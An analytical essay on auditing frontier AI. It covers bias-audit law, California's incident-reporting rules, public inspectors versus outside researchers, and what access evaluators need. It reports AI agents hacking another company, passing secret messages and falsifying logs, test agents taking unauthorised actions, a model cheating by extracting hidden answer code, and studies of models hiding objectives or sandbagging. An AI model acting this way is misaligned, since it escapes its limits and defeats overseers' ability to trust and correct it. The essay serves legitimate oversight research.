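They would also make every finding expire automatically when one of its key assumptions fails. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as management in depth, do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to check continuously for small changes. The federal bill's seven-day rule for correcting an outdated finding applies the same idea, though it depends on the IVO noticing that something has changed.

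None of the American texts uses these levels. Illinois requires the auditor to describe its methods and what it reviewed, so an expert could work out roughly how deep the audit went. Most readers of the published summary couldn't tell, and a developer could advertise a shallow audit in the same words as a deep one.

### The test in New York City

New York City has enforced a narrower mandate for private AI audits since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The city doesn't license the auditors.

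The central calculation is simple. The auditor divides the rate at which the software selects members of one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it advances 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is

$$\frac{0.21}{0.30} = 0.7$$

American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software, though ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

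For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so more than 95% of the employers had posted no audit.

The 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no such software. Others could decide that theirs fell outside the law, because the city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters glance at the scores before choosing can argue that people make the decisions. An outsider who finds nothing posted on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt, mistaken or cheating, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

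In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller faulted the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection for how it had enforced the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints, yet most of the auditors' test calls about the law to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so enforcement that depended on their complaints was always likely to find very little.

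Critics of private auditing can fairly point out that Local Law 144 gave the public very few audits in two years. Supporters reply that the city never really tried private auditing, because most employers never had to show anyone an audit. Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them, hardly anyone checked, and an employer could prefer risking a fine of at most $1,500 per violation to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Supporters are probably right about the cause, but this doesn't show that private auditors do good work, and Local Law 144 reveals little about how they would perform under a serious mandate.

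### Would the frontier laws repeat the mistake?

The newer laws avoid some of New York's problems. They apply to few companies, and the federal bill would have the government publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so anyone could see which of them had not posted an audit. The bill's fines are also hundreds of times higher than New York's.

The frontier laws still define some terms loosely. Auditors must decide whether a developer has "substantially complied" or reached "acceptable levels" of mitigation. They are supposed to apply generally accepted standards, but as Ajeya Cotra argued about loss-of-control risk, nobody has agreed on these yet. Local Law 144 had the opposite problem, because it set a precise measure but no pass mark.

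The definition of an incident also excludes some serious events. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's existing transparency law for frontier developers, because that law covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". The engrossed Illinois text has a similar definition, in which losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The federal bill drops that condition, so it might well have covered the attack. If an Illinois developer's agents broke into another company, an auditor checking how the developer responded to critical safety incidents that year could still find none to examine.

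## The case for public inspectors and uninvited researchers

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only within negotiated limits. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The public learned very little about what OpenAI knew at the time, though it learned a lot about what the agents did.

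A public inspector with legal powers could have asked about May. A researcher who tests AI systems without permission doesn't have to agree to a list of questions, although she can't see internal records. Supporters of the fourth view want more of both because neither needs an invitation from the company.

### Where a public body should do the checking

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, including those for aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an accident could hurt many outsiders, nobody understood the risk well, a company's claims were hard to verify, and the auditor had to see sensitive information.

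From these cases they derive a procedure for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the audit is, judging by the four conditions above. In a critical audit, independence matters more than speed, so the company shouldn't pick the auditor.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A public body can inspect a handful of companies but would struggle with thousands of products.
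3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

Private bodies do most of the testing of radio devices, because there are far too many for a regulator to test each one and a faulty device usually does little harm. Nuclear plants are few and an accident could be catastrophic, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at operating plants. These inspectors resemble embedded evaluators, except that the operator can't turn them away.

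Stein and colleagues would divide the auditing of advanced AI between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would use grey-box or white-box access to test for dangerous capabilities. Private auditors under public supervision could check management and most security practices, and run standard benchmarks. The scheme covers models and their developers but not the products that other companies build on them, such as the furniture retailer's chatbot.

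The case for public inspection depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. A longer version of the paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), scores each industry from 1 to 3 on the factors that call for different kinds of auditor. Finance gets 1.5, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI gets between 1.7, close to finance, and 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. The Hugging Face attack, which came after the paper, makes the low end harder to defend, at least for agents that can hack.

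Some of the measurements behind these scores are crude. To estimate public concern, Stein and colleagues counted Google News results, finding 43 million for the cybersecurity of nuclear plants and 50,000 for that of power grids. People surely don't worry 860 times as much about one as the other. The comparison also shows what governments do, but not whether it works. Aviation scores high and has a public regulator with strong legal powers, yet that regulator relied on employees of Boeing, the company it was supposed to check, for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

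### What public bodies can demand of a deployed model

Two of the best-known public testers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States, rely on voluntary agreements and can't compel cooperation.

Those agreements can still give the two institutes deep access. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave them such access to their systems to test safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. By May 2026, CAISI also had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). She notes that CAISI concentrates on national security risks and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which does not sound like an inspector's role.

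Britain's access proved fragile in September, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about future access, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

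The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, called in July for a British regulator that could compel access, set conditions for a model's release and step in when it causes harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a regulator would be of limited help, because an American developer could still keep a new model off the British market, and the US government might tell it to.

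The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has real legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Office does this work. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can:

- demand documents and other information from the developer;
- evaluate the model itself, through its ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including access to source code;
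- appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation;
- order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers suit investigations better than continuous monitoring. The Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has received don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a large-scale risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act doesn't give it a permanent feed of usage logs. The rules apply to models on the European market, so the Office may have little authority over one that a company in California uses only internally.

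### Why the July attack didn't trigger California's law

California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, recognises four kinds of incident:

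- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, on the same scale as in the federal IVO bill, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

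The attack caused no reported deaths or injuries and no catastrophic damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth is arguable because, according to Mission Local, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving the developer. They were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, but a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to make a model falsify its logs. Snow's conclusion might still be right if the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But it is one official's reading of the law, and no court has ruled on it.

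Soon after California's governor signed SB 53 in 2025, San Francisco Public Press summed up the law's treatment of hacking as "no harm, no need to report". By contrast, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 for pilots to report mistakes that hurt nobody, and the aviation regulator can waive penalties for many of those who use it. With these reports, investigators can fix a problem before it kills anyone.

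Even if OpenAI had been required to report the attack, the public might have learned nothing from the report. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well, but developers would be monitoring themselves.

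Britain is considering amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". The duty to report might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and power companies, which may not know that an AI agent attacked them.

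### What uninvited researchers need

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and began outputting text from its training data, including people's contact details. OpenAI had hired outside experts to test its models before release, but the fault was still there. The researchers needed only ordinary paid access and an idea that hadn't occurred to anyone else, or that nobody had followed up.

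The main argument for uninvited testing is that ten assessors chosen by a company bring only ten people's ideas about what might go wrong, and they often come from similar backgrounds. Outsiders also study harms that a company has little reason to commission work on. However, they face lawsuits, closed accounts and a lack of data, and each problem has a different proposed remedy.

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a plan for auditing AI systems in the United States, presented that year by Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability. She and three colleagues developed it in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). A national incident reporting system would show which AI systems most needed an audit. An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. A regulator would then require companies to give certified auditors the data they needed.

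Suppose customers report dozens of times that the retailer's chatbot invented a returns policy. A consumer group with certified auditors could take up the complaints and get the conversation records through the regulator. The group would have no contract with the retailer and would act for the people the chatbot had misled. An auditor under the federal IVO bill, by contrast, would have the developer as a client.

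Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) run much of this, because it already has legal access to companies and can enforce the law. But the FTC employs mostly lawyers and would need to hire a very different kind of employee. A count reproduced in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* puts monitors at 3% of its combined staff of monitors and lawyers, compared with 98% at the Food and Drug Administration. Certification would also make auditors depend on a form of invitation again, this time from the state, so an uncertified journalist would be no better off than before.

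Many AI companies' terms of use forbid things a tester has to do, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that companies should promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for this work, provided the researchers act in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. Researchers need both promises because a company can end a study without suing, by blocking the researcher's account.

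Someone also has to decide what counts as good faith. The company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it dislikes if it made that decision itself, but if nobody decides, a criminal who gets caught can claim to have been doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting an independent body review applications or appeals, which seems the fairest arrangement.

**A channel for reporting flaws.** A second paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system that passes each report to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a trick that defeats one model often works on others. Without it, a researcher who found that the retailer's chatbot revealed customers' addresses might have to tell the retailer, the developer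 and several rival developers, and might not know whom to contact at any of them.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives outside researchers a legal route to internal data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern large-scale risks, such as harm to children. If the regulator approves, it sends a formal request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes. The platform can ask on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative.

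The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 covers researchers' access to data already public on a platform. The Commission has enforced this right at least once, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing such access.

Article 40 may help with chatbots built into designated platforms, such as Grok on X. A standalone chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million threshold. The Commission began examining whether to designate it.

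Most of the other proposals exist only in fragments:

| Proposal | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | California's narrow duty; a duty under the EU AI Act to report serious incidents involving the most capable models; no national system in the United States |
| Board to oversee AI auditors | None in the United States; California's register of auditors is due by 2029 |
| Data access through a regulator | Article 40, for designated platforms and search engines in the EU |
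| Legal safe harbour | Some companies' voluntary policies; a 2022 policy against federal prosecution in the United States, which covers only good-faith security research |
| Flaw reporting | Individual companies' programmes, with no shared system that they must all use |

The American prosecution policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also may not protect someone who tests a model for bias or dangerous advice, since neither is clearly a security flaw.

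### Can governments attract the experts?

Governments pay less than AI companies. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people examining a single threat. They call the estimate rough and base it on an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The industry has since grown.

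Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can recruit some of these people. It has over 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2026, the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At an illustrative £250,000 a year for each expert, that would pay for 480 years of work, though some of the money will presumably go on computing. The expertise objection is therefore weaker against a well-funded institute with flexible pay than against an ordinary government department. Nobody has yet shown that several countries could do this at once, and they would be hiring from the same small pool.

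### Political control

Ministers can quickly redirect a public body. When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, changing "Safety" to "Security", it announced that the institute would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech". In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also promised that the institute's work wouldn't change, but a researcher who wanted to study bias there would have taken the announcement as discouragement. In the United States, the Trump administration reorganised CAISI, and industry sources told the New York Times that it had been "sidelined".

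Parliament or Congress could protect an inspectorate by writing its duties into law and giving its head a fixed term. This would make interference harder but not impossible. In 2025, President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners before their terms ended. Uninvited researchers are a useful backup. A university in Toronto can keep testing a model for bias after a minister in London loses interest, as long as the law protects its researchers and the company doesn't block their access.

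### Leaks and escaped agents

A public institute that holds several developers' unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. Stein and colleagues want security clearances for the most sensitive audits and precautions against leaking test questions, since a model trained on the questions can pass without being safe. Governments have experience protecting comparable secrets, including nuclear ones, but have also suffered serious breaches.

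Testing can be dangerous even if nobody steals anything. AISI ran 122 cyber tests over four days in July 2026 and recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that some of these actions reached real systems, though AISI found no resulting harm. Public inspectors evidently need the same containment as the companies they inspect. For many audits, sending the inspectors to the company, as nuclear regulators do, would be safer than sending them the model.

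### How much can the public see?

A researcher with an ordinary account sees only a model's answers. Those are enough for some audits, including tests of whether the model treats different groups unequally, but they can't show what OpenAI's managers knew in May. A safe harbour doesn't give her more access than a customer has.

Public inspectors could make up for much of this if they had to respond to what outsiders found. A researcher might show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice when a user writes in slang, but she can't tell how many patients have received that advice. An inspector who could require the company to search its logs could find out and publish the number without publishing the conversations. The EU has part of such a system. Its scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and researchers can send their findings to either body, but neither has to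 investigate when an outsider reports a flaw. In Britain and the United States, the national testing institutes can't force a company to search its logs.

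## How much access a monitor needs

The Illinois act and the federal bill both promise auditors whatever access is reasonably necessary, and the EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access. Neither standard specifies whether evaluators can read a model's private reasoning or only its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice. Developers tend to offer little access because each kind exposes something they want to protect, and evaluators usually ask for more. Researchers have begun to measure how much difference the extra access makes, and so far it depends mostly on what the monitor wants to find out.

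### From the public interface to the staff

The table lists kinds of access roughly in order, from what any customer has to what only an insider has. A company can grant any combination of them.

| Access | What a monitor can establish | What the company exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the service, with its filters, answers the tester | Little that customers don't already have, though skilled users can copy some of a model's abilities |
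| Output probabilities | How likely the model was to answer differently | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Raw chain of thought | Whether the model couldn't do a task or declined to, and whether it reasoned about cheating | Reasoning that a rival could use to train its own model |
| Versions without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals and filters | A dangerous tool, if it leaks or the evaluator misuses it |
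| Internals | Hidden knowledge, and weaknesses that ordinary messages don't trigger | Possibly enough to reconstruct the model |
| Training data and rewards | What the model could have learned, and what training encouraged | Methods of choosing and cleaning data |
| Usage logs | What real users asked and what they got | Users' private conversations |
| Documents and staff | What the company knew, what it decided and why | Security arrangements, and decisions that may look bad in court |

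Seeing output probabilities mainly reduces the number of queries a tester needs. Suppose a certain message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting an undeserved refund from the furniture retailer's chatbot, and the first word of the reply shows whether the refund was granted. A tester who sees only the replies would have to send the message about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. With the probabilities, the tester could measure the risk from a single reply. The reduction is smaller when the mistake could be worded in many ways.

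Internals include the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a message) and the gradients, which show how a small change at one point would affect the result. Full access normally also lets the monitor fine-tune the model (train it further) on her own examples.

Even complete access to a model's internals wouldn't show a monitor what users had asked it. Charnock and colleagues sort the information a company could share into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures. Their list omits records of real conversations because they were writing about tests for dangerous capabilities. Anyone monitoring a system in use has to negotiate for those logs separately.

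Even limited documentation can be useful. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results. Full reports of a company's tests would let an outsider examine what the company hadn't. Records and interviews also protect against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, such as testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole company.

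Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only query the model and gets minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. The middle level adds some internal signals and substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last. The highest level gives full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information, for instance when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

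They count access to raw chains of thought and to model versions without safeguards as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only what the model writes. "Black-box" can therefore describe both a student with a free account and METR testing an unreleased model without safeguards, so people debating whether black-box access is enough can easily mean different things by it.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

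Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, start from the fact that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try more than a small fraction. A tester can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but can't prove that a fault is absent. The result also depends on which messages the tester chooses. If the developer knows them in advance, it can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

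A tester who can only query the system also can't examine its parts separately. If the retailer's chatbot refuses to reveal a customer's address, the tester can't tell whether the model has learned not to reveal it or a filter blocked the reply. If it was the filter, the chatbot might start revealing addresses when the retailer loosens it.

An attacker with access to a model's gradients can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a message will push the model toward a bad answer. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on openly available models, then tried them on the closed ones. These black-box tests therefore relied on white-box access to other models.

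An auditor who can fine-tune a model can uncover capabilities that its safety training suppresses. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of that training, so the auditor can learn what someone who stole the model could get from it.

Access to a model's internals might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor may worry that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, she can only compare many pairs of answers. With access to the activations, she could test whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can, the model is much less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

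Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have access to code, data, documentation and internal test results, which they call outside-the-box access. They argue that a weak audit can do harm by making the public trust a system without good reason.

Their paper supports its argument with other people's experiments and doesn't compare auditors with different access on the same task. They acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Three of the co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which benefits if developers have to give evaluators deeper access. That interest doesn't affect the logical point that a finite number of queries can't prove that a fault is absent.

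Some later work supports them. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a white-box method that often found substantial bias in language models where a standard black-box test found little. But the researchers confirmed the bias with a different black-box test, so an outsider with better questions might have found it too.

METR ran into the limits of black-box access in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had the finished model, a version without safeguards, raw chains of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered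 neither figure robust.

METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because it was so easy to see. Better behaviour in a future model might only mean that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional test before release can't show whether this has happened, because finding out "requires deep access to internal systems".

### The case for limited access

While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. A company has an obvious interest in making it, but some independent researchers also see advantages in limited access.

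Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, but leave open which audits need more. Black-box access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and measures what the system does in practice. Limited access also allows more people to monitor a system, since a company can give it to hundreds of researchers but will probably open its training records to only a few.

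More recent experiments suggest that asking a model good questions can work better than inspecting its internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

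The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. Its three best tools were all black-box methods, in which a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts:

- With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of chatting. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time.
- With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal what kind of users it saw in training. This reached 53.2%.
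- With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. This reached 51.6%.

Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than these, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. Some internal evidence misled the agent, and the agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from useful evidence.

These results don't show that a free account is enough, because a customer can't make a chatbot complete raw text or write the customer's next message. The developer would have to provide a special interface, though it wouldn't have to share the weights. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the internals. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most thoroughly to hide their behaviour, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

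Access to the weights barely helped an AI auditor in one test on medical prediction models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 32 versions of models that predict how stroke patients will fare and planted a flaw in 24 of them. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. When Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two unflawed networks, its descriptions of them were only slightly more accurate ($R^2$ rose from 0.947 to 0.951, where 1 is perfect).

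It also raised many doubtful alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed the check, although most of the failures were real irregularities that were too small to qualify. These models take only 25 clinical measurements as input, so an auditor can explore their possible inputs far more thoroughly than a language model's.

### What Goyal, Cen and Ho measured

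Goyal and colleagues asked how far an auditor could make up for missing access with more queries or more computing power. In place of a human auditor, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and recorded how well the probe did. They then drew lines connecting the combinations that did equally well. If a line connects a combination with deep access and few queries to one with shallow access and many queries, an auditor with shallow access can match the accuracy of deep access by making more queries.

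They began with fairness. They trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, one of which was membership of a group. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap

$$\Delta = \left|\bar{f}_1 - \bar{f}_0\right|$$

where $\bar{f}_1$ and $\bar{f}_0$ are the classifier's average predictions for the two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while a view inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the fairness gap is defined entirely by the classifier's answers.

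Access mattered far more when the developer was dishonest. In this test, the auditor sends a question and the developer returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes that reversed the verdict but showed about the same confidence as the true response. They trained 1,500 more classifiers and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

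Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries per model. Seeing the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it still contained traces of the question the developer had really used. Together, these gains raised the average to about 0.69, so even with full access the average probe still made many mistakes. Using more than about 100 queries helped little.

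For lies, they used four full-sized language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). In an existing collection of transcripts, each model had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model with those instructions got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right. The average AUROC scores were:

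| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave better results than 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, which suggests that a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit while revealing a small part of the model. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

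Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text. Mistral was also the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one unfamiliar kind, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and access to hidden layers gave slightly worse results than access to output probabilities alone. More training data often made results worse too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had become too specialized in one kind of lie. This is a serious problem for a monitor, who usually doesn't know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

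Auditors can substitute one resource for another in some tasks but not others. An auditor measuring a fairness gap can make up for limited access with more queries, but auditors who see only yes-or-no answers can't detect swapped responses, however many queries they make. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

But these numbers are a poor guide to what a law should require. The audits were simulated, and two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. The probes learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks, and they couldn't follow up a suspicious reply with a new question. The contour maps also show the best of 64 runs, which makes every combination look better than it typically was. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, so the small gains from increasing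 it don't mean that METR could manage without free tokens for running agents.

Most importantly, the researchers didn't test access to usage logs, training data, internal documents or interviews, so their experiment can't settle the November argument about whether assessors at OpenAI should be able to speak freely to staff. The researchers suggest adding logs and documents in later work.

### The auditing game of 2025

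In an earlier experiment, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four human teams investigate it without knowing what the objective was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to the interface did not.

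The 2025 game is the most direct evidence that deeper access helps people find what a model is hiding, but only one team was limited to the interface, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The game also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. If the training data did, that could explain why the results of *AuditBench* seem to suggest the opposite, since its agent could use activations but never saw the training data. User sampling, one of that agent's best tools, also comes from the paper on the 2025 game, so the team limited to the interface might have been able to learn more through it than it did.

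Deeper access doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that concealed their abilities still classified only two of five models correctly after getting more access.

### Time and computing power

A company can grant deep access and still prevent a thorough evaluation by allowing too little time. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious faults, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed for technical reasons.

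Longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 days that the results no longer describe what customers get. These objections are weaker for monitoring a released system, because there is no launch to delay.

Limits on use work much like limits on time. In this invented example, an agent does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 long tasks, each task takes 10 hours, and the company lets a monitor run 20 at once. In a week of continuous running, she can complete 320 tasks, which gives her a chance of

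$$1 - 0.999^{320} \approx 0.27$$

of seeing the behaviour even once. Four weeks would allow 1,340 tasks and raise the chance to about 74%. She could get almost the same result in one week if the company let her run 80 tasks at once, provided someone paid for the computing.

AI auditors may ease the shortage of human auditing time, though somebody still has to check the alarms they raise. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 16 minutes to audit one of Liu and Yang's stroke models.

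### Three questions and the least access each needs

| Question | Least access that could answer it | Access that would add little |
|---|---|---|
| Does the retailer's chatbot refuse refunds more often to customers with foreign-sounding names? | The public interface, with permission to send a few thousand messages | Weights, training data |
| How many of a popular chatbot's users got dangerous advice about drug doses last month? | Usage logs, or a search of them that the monitor controls | Weights, versions without safeguards |
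| Did training teach a model to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitors? | Saved versions from before and after the training, raw chains of thought, reward and monitoring records, and staff who can explain them | The public interface |

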